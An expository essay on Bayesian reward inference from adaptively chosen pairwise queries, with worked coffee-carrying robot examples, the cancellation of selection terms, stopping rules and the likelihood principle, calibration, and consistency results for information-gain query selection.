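# Whether adaptively chosen queries can be ignored in Bayesian reward inference

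## Learning a reward by asking chosen questions

Reward inference means estimating a person's goals from their choices. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every course of action, with higher numbers for better ones. People who build robots and language models use reward inference because they rarely manage to write such a rule by hand.

The settings vary. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee over a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) rank students' essays from comparisons of two essays at a time. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which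 people compare pairs of responses from a language model and developers train a reward model on their choices.

Answering questions takes people time, and a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Designers therefore try to ask informative questions, using a selection rule, which is a procedure that picks the next question. The rule is usually adaptive, meaning that it uses the answers so far. A Bayesian learner then interprets the answers as if the questions had been fixed in advance, even when earlier answers determined which questions were asked.

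### Reward, query, answer, posterior

In the coffee task, Merker and colleagues describe each possible movement of the arm (a trajectory) by a few features: its distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its distance from the person, and how upright the cup stays. A reward function is linear in these features if it multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

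Here ξ is a trajectory, the φs are its features, which the engineers supply, and the ws are the weights. The weights represent how much this particular person cares about each feature, and they are all the learner has to find. The linear form is a convenience, and Zhou and Biyik replace the weighted sum with a neural network while keeping the rest of the set-up, though this makes the calculation harder.

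A query is a question put to the person, here a pair of trajectories A and B, and the answer is the one the person prefers. Before any answers come in, the learner holds a prior, a set of probabilities over the possible weights w. It also needs a noise model, which supplies the probability of each answer for a given query and a given w. Hold the answer fixed at what the person actually chose, let w vary, and these same probabilities become the likelihood of w. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the answer. For several answers, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, write it as one long product:

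posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(answer 1 | query 1, w) × … × P(answer K | query K, w)

They also state the assumption behind the product, which is that the answers are independent of one another once the reward is given.

### Two noise models that agree on pairs

People do not always pick the option that suits them better, so the noise model has to leave room for slips. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score and sets the log-odds of preferring A to B equal to the difference between the scores:

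log [P(A) / P(B)] = s(A) − s(B)

The Boltzmann-rational model covers any number of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to demonstrations, physical corrections and even the act of switching a robot off, by treating each as a choice from some set of alternatives. The probability of choosing option c grows exponentially with its reward:

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

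The sum runs over every option c′ on offer, and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person chooses the better one.

With only A and B on offer, P(A) and P(B) share the same denominator. Divide one by the other and it cancels, leaving exp(β R(A)) / exp(β R(B)). The logarithm of that ratio is β(R(A) − R(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with βR as the score. For pairwise queries, then, the two names refer to a single formula:

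P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The formula has two theoretical justifications. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives it by assuming that random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each option's reward and the person picks the option with the highest total. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) description of a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. Both derivations show that the formula is mathematically tidy, but neither is evidence that people answer this way.

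### Why the scale has to be fixed

An option that is one unit better is chosen about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% of the time when β is 3. The probability of choosing the better option approaches 1/2 as β falls to zero and 1 as β grows without limit.

β appears in the formula only as a multiplier of the reward, so the data can determine only the products of β with the weights. For example, a person with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a β of 1 gives every possible answer to every possible query with the same probability as a person with weights (0.3, 0.4) and a β of 2, so no number of comparisons will tell them apart. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows this for choice models of this type, where the common fix is to set the multiplier to 1 and estimate the weights. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011)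 uses a similar fix for a closely related noise model, rescaling the unknown function until the noise has a standard size.

One can also fix the reward and estimate β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave each person a known reward function and asked them to answer according to it, which left β as the only unknown. They used four such calibration rewards with five answers each. Horter and colleagues observe that researchers working on language models usually use a constant β for everyone and every comparison.

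Merker and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector w at 1. If β is also fixed, the length of w determines how consistent a person's answers are, as β otherwise would. A short vector describes a person whose answers hardly depend on the features, and the cap limits how consistent anyone can be in the model. Bierlaire warns that a parameter the data cannot identify still exists, and that this matters when one applies the model in a particular context. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high makes the learner overconfident.

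### One update with numbers

Cut the coffee task down to two features, distance from the laptop and distance from the person, and suppose that only three weight vectors are possible:

- laptop-only, (1, 0)
- person-only, (0, 1)
- mixed, (0.6, 0.8)

Each starts with a probability of one third, and β is 1. In the first query, route A scores 2 more than route B on distance from the laptop and 2 less on distance from the person.

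The difference R(A) − R(B) is 2 under the laptop-only weights and −2 under the person-only weights. Under the mixed weights it is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. The formula converts these differences into probabilities of 0.881, 0.119 and 0.401 that the person picks A.

Suppose the person picks A. Multiplying each probability by the prior of one third gives 0.294, 0.040 and 0.134, which add up to 0.467. Dividing by that total gives posterior probabilities of 0.629 for laptop-only, 0.085 for person-only and 0.286 for mixed. The answer nearly doubles the probability of the laptop-only weights but doesn't rule out the other two.

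### Choosing the next query

To decide what to ask, the learner needs to estimate how useful a query will be before it knows the answer. The standard measure is expected information gain, the average fall in the entropy of the posterior that the noise model predicts a query will bring. Entropy is zero when one possibility has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. For the three equally likely candidates in the example, it is 1.585 bits. It falls to 1.240 bits if the person picks A and to 1.284 bits if the person picks B. Weighted by the predicted chances of the two answers (0.467 and 0.533), the average is 1.263 bits, so the query has an expected information gain of about 0.32 bits.

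Houlsby and colleagues popularised an equivalent form that is easier to compute and interpret. It is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights. Here that is 0.997 − 0.675, which is again 0.32. A good query is one whose answer the learner cannot predict now but could predict with some confidence if it knew which candidate reward was correct.

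The table gives the expected information gain, in bits, of four kinds of query at the start and after each possible answer to the first query.

| Query | A's lead over B (laptop, person) | At the start | After answer A | After answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even trade-off | +2, −2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Lopsided trade-off | +3, −1 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Near-identical routes | +0.2, −0.2 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
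| A better on both | +2, +2 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The last query is uninformative because all three candidates predict the same answer. A choice between near-identical routes reveals little because the person answers almost at random whatever the weights are. Earlier methods could still choose such routes. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose queries by the volume of candidate rewards that the answer would remove. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score on this criterion. Their example is a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Expected information gain gives a pair of identical trajectories the lowest possible score.

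The learner computes the expected information gain of each available query, asks the best one, updates the posterior on the answer, and repeats. Planning the whole sequence at once is computationally intractable in general, so the learner looks one step ahead. Bıyık and colleagues show that this greedy approach loses only a bounded amount of information if the queries come from a finite set and sampling error is ignored. The example has three weight vectors, but real problems have a continuum of them, so the learner usually draws a large sample from the posterior and averages over it.

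In the example, the learner first asks about the even trade-off, which is the best query at the start. If the person picks A, the best next query is a fresh pair of routes with the same even trade-off. If the person picks B, the best next query is the lopsided trade-off. Suppose the person picks A and then picks B on the fresh pair. Multiplying in the likelihood of the second answer gives posterior probabilities of 0.233 for laptop-only, 0.233 for person-only and 0.534 for mixed, which seems sensible for someone whose two answers conflict.

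### Three senses of ignoring the selection

That second multiplication used the query and the answer, but not the fact that the learner asked a second even trade-off only because the first answer was A. Ellis and colleagues write the selection rule as a separate function of the earlier data, and it does not appear in their formula for the posterior. Jayasinghe and colleagues, by contrast, warn that adaptive pairing can bias estimates, because the outcomes determine the pairs and so the observations are not independent. When may a learner compute its posterior as if the queries had been fixed in advance? This is difficult to answer partly because "ignoring" the selection can mean at least three things.

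Query selection is ignorable if leaving the selection rule out of the posterior calculation does not change the result. A short proof shows that this holds whenever the rule uses no information about the person beyond the recorded queries and answers.

Computing the posterior correctly does not guarantee that it is calibrated, or that the learned reward will predict choices well on the target queries, the ones that matter in use. In the example, the learner ends with a probability of 0.534 for the mixed weights. A user who takes that figure at face value is assuming that, among many cases in which the learner reports 0.534, the thing in question is true about 53.4% of the time. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied learners that choose data by expected information gain. They measured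 active learning bias, the amount by which a learner's error on the target distribution exceeds the error of the best-fitting parameter. They found that this bias appears when the assumed model is wrong, and that in linear models it grows as the model gets worse.

The remaining sense concerns what to ask next. The choice of selection rule matters here, even though the rule cancels out of the inference. The figures in the table are calculated from the noise model, so if people do not answer as it predicts, the learner misjudges which queries are informative as well as misreading the answers. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, an early paper on such criteria, identifies the assumption of a correct hypothesis space as perhaps their main weakness. Even with a correct noise model, information gain can favor questions of little use. Ellis and colleagues point out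 that it counts uncertainty about every weight alike, including a weight that affects only a handful of trajectories, so the learner can use its questions on distinctions that hardly change any comparison it will later have to make.

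## Ignorable selection and the premises behind it

A learner can leave its selection rule out of the posterior calculation if premises 1 to 3 below hold. The proof does not use premise 4, but the posterior deserves little trust if that premise fails.

1. The next query depends on the person's reward only through the recorded history, meaning the earlier queries and answers.
2. Each answer depends only on the reward and the current query.
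3. The prior treats the reward and any unknown parameters of the selection rule as independent.
4. The noise model is correct: for some reward function, it gives the true probability of every answer to every query.

### How the selection terms cancel

Let q₁ be the first query and y₁ its answer, and so on up to K, and let hₖ be the record after k answers. The weights are w, as before. The letter ψ stands for whatever the analyst does not know about the selection rule, for instance how often it picks a query at random. To get the probability of the whole record, multiply the probabilities of its events in the order in which they happened:

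P(record | w, ψ) = P(q₁ | w, ψ) × P(y₁ | q₁, w, ψ) × P(q₂ | h₁, w, ψ) × P(y₂ | h₁, q₂, w, ψ) × …

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any learner and any person. Premise 1 removes w from every query term, because the reward has no influence on the next query beyond what the history already contains. Premise 2 removes the history and ψ from every answer term. The remaining factors fall into two groups:

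P(record | w, ψ) = S(ψ) × L(w)

S(ψ) = P(q₁ | ψ) × P(q₂ | h₁, ψ) × … × P(q_K | h_{K−1}, ψ)

L(w) = P(y₁ | q₁, w) × P(y₂ | q₂, w) × … × P(y_K | q_K, w)

L(w) is the likelihood the learner would use for a fixed list of queries. S(ψ) contains the selection terms, which may be hard to compute but do not depend on w.

If the analyst knows the rule exactly, there is no ψ and S is just a number. Bayes' rule gives

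posterior(w) = prior(w) × S × L(w) / Σ prior(w′) × S × L(w′)

where the sum runs over all candidate weights w′. S multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum, so it cancels.

If the analyst does not know the rule exactly, the calculation starts from a joint prior over w and ψ, which premise 3 splits into prior(w) × prior(ψ). The joint posterior is then proportional to

[prior(w) × L(w)] × [prior(ψ) × S(ψ)]

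Summing over ψ gives the posterior for w alone. The right-hand bracket then has the same value for every w, so rescaling removes it. Rougier (2017), in *Principles for Statistical Inference*, proves this step for any experiment in which an unwanted parameter governs only a part of the data that carries no direct information about the parameter of interest.

Jayasinghe and colleagues worry that adaptive pairing makes the observations dependent, and it does. If a learner asks a lopsided question only after answer B, the second query reveals information about the first answer. The proof allows this dependence. It requires each answer to be independent of the earlier ones given the weights and the current query, which holds for a person who considers each question afresh.

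### One record from three selection rules

In the coffee task, a person picked A on an even trade-off and then B on a fresh pair with the same trade-off. At least three learners could have produced this record. One follows a fixed plan of asking two even trade-offs. Another maximises expected information gain, which also leads it to ask a second even trade-off after answer A. A third draws each query at random from the task's four kinds.

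The table gives the probability of the record under each candidate reward.

| Learner | Selection terms | Laptop-only | Person-only | Mixed | Posterior for mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 1 × 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.240 | 0.534 |
| Information gain | 1 × 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.240 | 0.534 |
| Random draw | 1/4 × 1/4 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.0150 | 0.534 |

The random learner was sixteen times less likely to produce this record, but that factor is the same for every candidate, so it cannot favor any of them. If the first answer had been B, the fixed plan would have chosen another even trade-off, while the information-gain learner would have chosen a lopsided one. The first answer was not B, so this difference has no effect on the posterior.

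Suppose the analyst has only the log file. The software asked the most informative query, except that with some unknown probability ψ it drew one at random from the four kinds. Each query in the record was therefore chosen with probability 1 − ¾ψ, so S(ψ) = (1 − ¾ψ)². The record supports small values of ψ more than large ones. How the queries were chosen adds no information about the weights, as long as the prior for ψ doesn't depend on the person's weights.

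The choice of opening query could depend on the person. Suppose an installer who always judges people correctly met the household and set the software to open with an even trade-off with probability 0.8 for people who care about only one feature and 0.2 for people who care about both. The opening query is now evidence about the person, and including its likelihood cuts the posterior probability of the mixed weights from 0.534 to 0.222. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) treat the choice of experiment in such cases as additional data, which is the right correction whenever the analyst can say how the choice depended on the parameter.

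The log file would look the same if the noise model were wrong. Suppose the person presses the wrong button on one answer in ten, and the learners do not know this. Premises 1 to 3 still hold, the selection terms still cancel, and all three learners still report 0.534 for the mixed weights. An analyst who knew about the slips would have computed 0.437. So the cancellation guarantees only that an adaptive learner and one with a fixed list make the same mistake when given the same record. Over a longer run, the selection rule does affect the result, because when the noise model is wrong, the best-fitting reward depends on which queries the learner asked.

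### Unasked queries as missing answers

The term "ignorable" comes from the study of missing data, specifically a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Rougier gives the example of a researcher who approaches m people and gets responses from only n of them. A researcher who analyses only those n responses is assuming that the tendency to respond carries no information about the relationship under study. If that assumption is false, the analysis suffers from selection bias.

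A learner that asks ten of a thousand possible queries has 990 missing answers, and the selection rule determines which ones are missing. Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, states Rubin's ignorability as two conditions. Given what the analyst has recorded, whether an outcome is missing must be independent of the outcome itself. The prior must also treat the parameters of the outcomes as independent of the parameters of the missing-data mechanism.

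An adaptive selection rule uses answers, but it can still satisfy the condition on outcomes because all the answers it uses are recorded. Premises 1 and 2 state this for a sequence of queries, with the history as the recorded information. Premise 3 is the condition on the prior. According to Linero, people sometimes mistakenly use "ignorability" to mean the condition on outcomes alone. Without independent priors, the analyst has to model the selection mechanism even if the condition on outcomes holds, as the installer example shows.

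The two conditions also differ in how one would check them. An engineer can read the code to confirm that the selection rule has access only to the log. Independence in the prior describes what the analyst believes, so it cannot be confirmed from a log. Linero argues that in models with very many parameters, this independence amounts to a strong belief that selection bias is close to zero.

### Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

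Deciding when to stop asking questions is a special case of deciding what to ask next, where one option is to ask nothing more. Statisticians argued about this case for decades before anyone applied the result to robots.

Rougier writes the decision to continue after each observation as a probability that depends only on the observations so far. These probabilities multiply the likelihood by a factor that does not contain the parameter, as the selection terms do. In an example he borrows from the statistician Debabrata Basu, someone tosses a coin and gets T, H, T, T, H, H, T, H, H, H. The plan may have been to toss ten times, or until six heads had appeared, or until three heads came in a row, or until heads led tails by two. All four plans end at the tenth toss, and a Bayesian who has fixed a prior for the coin gets the same posterior under each.

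Frequentist statistics gives a different verdict, and the standard example translates easily into queries. A person faces the same kind of trade-off twelve times and picks A nine times and B three times. Let θ be the probability of picking A. If the learner had planned to ask twelve questions, the number of As has a binomial distribution. If it had planned to ask until the person picked B three times, the number of As has a negative binomial distribution. The two likelihoods are

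220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³

The constants count the orders in which the answers could have come, and the dependence on θ is identical.

To test whether the person is indifferent (θ = ½), a frequentist adds up the probabilities of results at least as extreme as the observed one. Under the twelve-question plan, these are nine, ten, eleven or twelve As, with a total probability of 299/4096, or 0.073. Under the three-B plan, they are nine or more As, with no upper limit, and the total is 67/2048, or 0.033. (Berger and Wolpert print 0.0338, a small error that doesn't affect the conclusion.) At the customary threshold of 0.05, the result is significant under the three-B plan but not under the twelve-question plan, although the person gave the same answers. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior on θ finds a probability of 0.046 that θ is ½ or less, whichever plan the learner followed.

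The likelihood principle generalises the Bayesian verdict to everyone. It holds that all the evidence that data give about a parameter lies in the likelihood function, up to a constant factor, so the two plans give equal evidence and any method that treats them differently is at fault. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the principle from more modest ones. In Rougier's version of the argument, the premises are:

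- **Indifference.** If two outcomes of the same experiment are equally probable under every value of the parameter, they give the same evidence.
- **Conditionality.** If a chance event independent of the parameter decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment actually run counts. A laboratory may have an accurate instrument that is busy 80% of the time and a poor one that is usually free. Someone who happens to get the accurate one should not widen the error bars to allow for the other.

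Applied to the twelve answers, the proof uses a weighted coin that chooses the twelve-question plan with probability 1/5 and the three-B plan with probability 4/5. The outcome "twelve-question plan, nine As" then has probability 1/5 × 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³, which is 44 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The outcome "three-B plan, nine As" has probability 4/5 × 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³, which is also 44 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. By indifference, the two outcomes give the same evidence. By conditionality, the coin is irrelevant, so nine As give the same evidence under either plan.

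Not everyone accepts this. Berger and Wolpert, who defend the principle, report that Birnbaum himself came close to rejecting it and that George Barnard, an early supporter, came to support only a limited version. Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, objects that designs with the same reported likelihood can have different underlying likelihood functions, and that a valid likelihood must contain at least the information needed to carry out the experiment. In Basu's example, an experimenter who wrote down only "six heads in ten" could not have followed the rule about three heads in a row. A query learner meets Lindsey's requirement if its log contains everything the selection rule used.

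A Bayesian need not take a side in this dispute. The posterior depends on the data only through the likelihood, and multiplying the likelihood by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged. The result about selection therefore follows without adopting the likelihood principle as a separate axiom. Berger and Wolpert agree with I. J. Good that this makes Birnbaum's derivation mainly a sociological contribution, but they think it was a substantial one because it reached people who would not accept a prior.

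The selection rule can be ignored only if the prior does not depend on the design. Some Bayesians use "noninformative" priors derived from the sampling distribution, such as Harold Jeffreys's, and these differ between the two plans. For the twelve answers, Jeffreys's priors give a posterior mean for θ of 0.731 under the twelve-question plan and 0.760 under the three-B plan.

### The frequentist reply

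A frequentist judges a method by how often it would go wrong in repeated use, so the stopping rule matters a great deal. Berger and Wolpert show that an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the sample mean lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is certain to stop eventually. The usual 95% interval then excludes zero every time, even when the true value is zero.

*On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021) considers a milder case, a trial that enrols up to 1,000 patients and declares the drug effective as soon as the posterior probability of a positive effect exceeds 0.95. If the drug does nothing, a single analysis at the end gives a false positive 5% of the time. Five equally spaced analyses raise this to 13%, and an analysis after every patient raises it to 39%. Regulators generally want this rate controlled. The designers of the BNT162b2 COVID-19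 vaccine trial used a Bayesian method with four interim analyses, but still set their stopping thresholds to hold the rate at 2.5%.

One of several Bayesian answers, which Zhou and Ji credit to the statistician Donald Berry, is that nobody can plan to reach a posterior probability of 0.95. If the probability is 0.94 now, its expected value after the next observation is also 0.94. This is correct, but the expectation averages over the learner's own posterior, so it would not reassure someone asking specifically about a drug that does nothing.

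I think Berger and Wolpert's answer is better described as a challenge to the prior. Anyone who thinks the effect might be exactly zero should give zero some prior probability. Suppose that probability is one half, and the other half is spread over a normal distribution with variance 10. If the mean of 10,000 observations with variance 1 is three standard errors from zero, the posterior probability that the effect is exactly zero is still about 0.78, so an experimenter who sampled until the data looked impressive has not shown that there is an effect.

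They also retell John Pratt's story about the problem with taking unrealised events into account. A statistician analyses 25 measurements, all between 72 and 99, from an instrument that reads only up to 100. The experimenter explains that a second instrument was available for higher readings, and the statistician is satisfied. When the second instrument turns out to have been broken at the time, the statistician insists on a new analysis, although nobody would have used that instrument on any of the 25 measurements. Adjusting a reward posterior for questions the learner would have asked after different answers is the same sort of correction.

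I think both sides calculate correctly but answer different questions. The false positive rate is how often a useless drug would appear to work across many trials, while the posterior is what someone who accepts the prior should believe after this particular trial. A reward learner's posterior likewise depends on the prior and the data observed. It does not imply that the learner's estimates are unbiased for each particular true reward, and under adaptive selection they usually are not.

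### Selection still matters before the answers come in

Some selection rules are still better than others. Berger and Wolpert construct two experiments to separate the value of a result from the value of an experiment. Both experiments have three possible outcomes and test the same two hypotheses.

| Outcome | Experiment 1: probability under H₀, H₁ | Experiment 2: probability under H₀, H₁ | Likelihood ratio in both |
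|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.09 | 0.26, 0.026 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.055 | 0.73, 0.803 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.855 | 0.01, 0.171 | 0.058 |

An observed outcome supports the same conclusion whichever experiment produced it. But the first experiment usually produces an outcome that gives fairly strong evidence, while the second usually produces outcome 2, which gives almost none. Starting from even odds, the expected information gain is 0.59 bits for the first and 0.14 bits for the second. Averaging over the outcome is legitimate while it is unknown, but the average has no further use once the outcome is observed.

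The same goes for deciding whether to continue. Zhou and Ji construct a Bayesian trial design in which identical data call for different decisions under different schedules of future analyses, because the value of continuing depends on which analyses are still to come. They conclude that neither Bayesians nor frequentists can appeal to the likelihood principle to defend their own way of designing such trials. Likewise, two selection rules can give a query learner the same posterior, but the value of asking another question can still differ between them.

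The choice of queries also depends on the goal. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues) proposes measuring information gain in the space of predictions, because information about the parameters can be of little use for prediction. A poorly chosen goal wastes queries but does not corrupt the inference from the answers.

A wrong hypothesis space is more serious. MacKay's 1992 paper, *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derives three selection criteria from three views of what the learner wants information about. His warning about the hypothesis space applies to all three, so changing the goal does not avoid the problem. *Model-based Design for GPs*, a textbook chapter on Gaussian processes (flexible models of an unknown function), similarly warns experimenters that what they think they know before collecting data is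 often wrong. It suggests that if they know little, it is reasonable to spread the measurements evenly over the range of possible inputs.

When the person who presses the wrong button one time in ten chooses between routes A and B, and A is better by 5 on both features, all three candidate rewards predict A with a probability above 0.99. The query therefore has almost no expected information gain, and the learner has no reason to ask it. Yet the person would pick B about one time in ten, and a few dozen such queries would expose the faulty noise model. Expected information gain measures only what a query can reveal about which candidate is right, so a learner that follows it may never ask the queries that would show that all of them are wrong.

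## Calibration averaged over the prior

When the four premises hold, the learner's posterior is calibrated on average over people whose rewards follow the learner's prior. It may not be calibrated for one fixed person whom the learner questions repeatedly, and adaptive questioning can easily bias an estimate for that person.

### A learner that stops at the first yes

A learner asks someone whether the robot arm should take a longer route to keep the coffee away from the laptop. The person says yes with probability θ each time, independently, and the learner's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The learner stops after the first yes or after two answers, whichever comes first.

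The obvious estimate of θ is the share of yes answers. That share is 1 if the person says yes at once, ½ after a no and then a yes, and 0 after two nos. Its expected value is

θ × 1 + θ(1 − θ) × ½ = θ + θ(1 − θ)/2

which is too high for everyone except people who always or never say yes. For θ = 0.5 it is 0.625. The stopping rule is to blame, because an early yes ends the questioning and stands, while an early no gives the person a chance to offset it.

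The posterior is still right. The table follows 600 people whose θs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Answers | People | Posterior mean of θ | Posterior probability that θ is above ½ | People in the row whose θ is above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 300 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 225 |
| No, yes | 100 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 |
| No, no | 200 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 25 |

Someone with a θ of 0.9 is three times as likely to say yes at once as someone with a θ of 0.3, so the 300 people in the top row tend to have higher values of θ. Their average θ is 2/3, which is the value the learner reports. The three posterior means occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and their weighted average is 1/2, the prior mean.

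The posterior mean is biased for a fixed person. It averages 0.65 when θ is 0.9 and 0.31 when θ is 0.1. Adaptive stopping has little to do with this. A learner that always asked two questions would have average posterior means of 0.70 and 0.30 for the same two people, because two answers cannot move the posterior mean far from the prior mean.

The only function of the answers that is unbiased for every θ is the estimate that equals 1 if the first answer is yes and 0 otherwise. Few people would want to use it, because it gives the same estimate, zero, to a person who said no twice and to a person who said no and then yes.

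So an estimate can be biased even when the posterior is calibrated. We calculate bias by averaging over the answers one person might have given, whereas we assess calibration by averaging over the people who might have given a particular set of answers.

### The same guarantee under any selection rule

The second kind of average does not depend on how the learner picks its questions. In *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, Kujala (2016) proves that, with adaptive queries, the next answer does not change the posterior mean of any quantity on average. Donald Berry pointed out the same thing for clinical trials. Kujala also proves that this sequence of posterior means converges to a finite limit, though the limit need not be the true value.

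Zhou and Ji apply this to clinical trials. They distinguish operating characteristics, which are averages over a series of trials with different true effects, from frequentist properties, which are averages over imaginary repetitions of a single trial with one true effect. Suppose the drugs under test come from the population that the prior describes, and investigators declare a drug effective as soon as the posterior probability of a positive effect passes 0.95. Then at most 5% of the drugs they declare effective are useless or harmful, whatever the number and timing of their analyses. This is because the posterior probability that a declaration is wrong is below 5% whenever a trial stops with one, so the average over all such declarations is also below 5%.

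This is consistent with the 39% false positive rate for a drug with exactly no effect when investigators look after every patient. The prior in that example is a normal distribution centred on zero with a variance of 1, so half of the drugs have a negative effect. The bound for the whole population then implies that investigators wrongly approve at most 5.3% (0.05/0.95) of the drugs that do not work. Most of these drugs are clearly bad and never look good for long. A drug with an effect of precisely zero is about the hardest case, but the prior makes it rare.

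### Paninski's theorem

Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, since a learner that never updated its prior would be calibrated too. The designer also needs the posterior to concentrate around the true parameter. A posterior is consistent if the probability it gives to any neighbourhood of the true parameter, however small, approaches 1 as answers accumulate.

Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, states conditions under which a learner that always asks the query with the highest expected information gain has a consistent posterior. The noise model is correct, and in addition:

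- The possible parameter values form a closed and bounded set.
- The log-probability of an answer changes gradually with the parameter, with one limit on the rate of change for all queries.
- The prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true value.
- For every wrong value there is a query that could tell it apart from the true one.
- The set of queries is compact, which roughly means that a finite number of them come close to representing all the rest.

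With somewhat more smoothness, the posterior also takes on the shape of a normal distribution, and its variance can be compared with what random queries would give. The comparison uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the answers respond to a small change in the parameter. For a single parameter and N queries,

variance with random queries ≈ 1 / (N × average information per query)

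variance with the most informative queries ≈ 1 / (N × highest information of any query)

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the adaptive learner is never worse in the long run, and it is better unless every query is equally informative.

A version of the coffee task shows how much adaptive questioning helps. Let x be the extra distance from the laptop that a detour adds, let θ be the distance at which the person is indifferent, and let the log-odds of accepting the detour be x − θ. If p is the chance of acceptance, the Fisher information of a query is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 for a detour at the point of indifference. The variance of the adaptive learner's estimate is therefore about 4/N after N queries. If the learner instead draws x at random from a range ten units wide centred on θ, the average information is 0.099 and the variance is about 10.1/N, so random questioning needs about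 two and a half times as many answers for the same variance. With a rationality coefficient of 3 in place of 1, it needs 7.5 times as many, which agrees with Paninski's finding that the advantage grows roughly in proportion to how sharply the answers switch from no to yes. If the person never makes a mistake, each well-chosen question halves the remaining range, and the error shrinks exponentially.

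With several parameters, the theorem compares the determinants of the two covariance matrices. A determinant measures the overall volume of uncertainty, so adaptive queries may still leave more uncertainty about a particular weight than random queries would.

Kujala points out that Paninski's proofs are incomplete and gives full ones under weaker conditions. The learner does not have to find the best query each time, as long as its queries eventually always achieve some fixed fraction of the best available information gain. Kujala's conditions place no restriction on the prior, but the conclusion holds for "almost any" true parameter, meaning the exceptions have a total prior probability of zero. The guarantee still covers only the people whom the prior allows for.

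### Questions a greedy learner never gets round to

Paninski gives two examples in which the learner gets stuck. In one, a person has a threshold on each of two scales and answers at random below either threshold. Above the left threshold, the person says yes with a probability well away from one half, say 90%, and above the right threshold with a probability closer to one half, say 70%. With those figures, the best question about the left threshold is worth 0.148 bits and the best one about the right threshold is worth 0.030 bits. These values never fall, because the learner can always find a point that splits the range in which a threshold may lie, however narrow that range is. The learner therefore keeps asking about the left threshold, locating it ever more precisely, and never asks about the right one. A learner that asked at random would find both. This example violates the condition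 on gradual change because the answer probabilities jump at a threshold.

The other example breaks the condition on the set of queries. There are infinitely many items, each with its own unknown quality, and each question gives a noisy reading of one item. Once the learner knows something about one item, asking about an untouched item is more informative, so it never returns to any item often enough to determine its quality. Here too random questioning is consistent, as long as every item has some chance of being selected. Paninski suggests mixing in random queries at a rate that declines over time, and leaves the general proof to the reader.

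Both learners remain calibrated throughout. If the priors for the two thresholds are independent, the posterior for the right threshold is still its prior after a million questions, so anyone can see from it that the learner has learned nothing about that threshold. The learner wastes questions, but its posterior is not misleading.

### Convergence for adaptive Bradley–Terry comparisons

Jayasinghe and colleagues prove a similar result for the model they use to rank essays, under any selection rule that depends only on past comparisons. They assume a fixed number of essays, no two equally good, and answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. If every pair of essays gets at least some fixed positive share of the comparisons in the long run, the posterior concentrates on the true scores and the probability it gives to the correct ranking approaches 1. If the average Fisher information per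 comparison also converges, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

Their proof also addresses their concern that adaptive pairing makes the observations dependent. The difference between each answer and the probability the true scores gave it has an expected value of zero, whatever happened earlier and whichever pair the rule chose as a result. A version of the law of large numbers applies to sums of such differences even when the answers are dependent.

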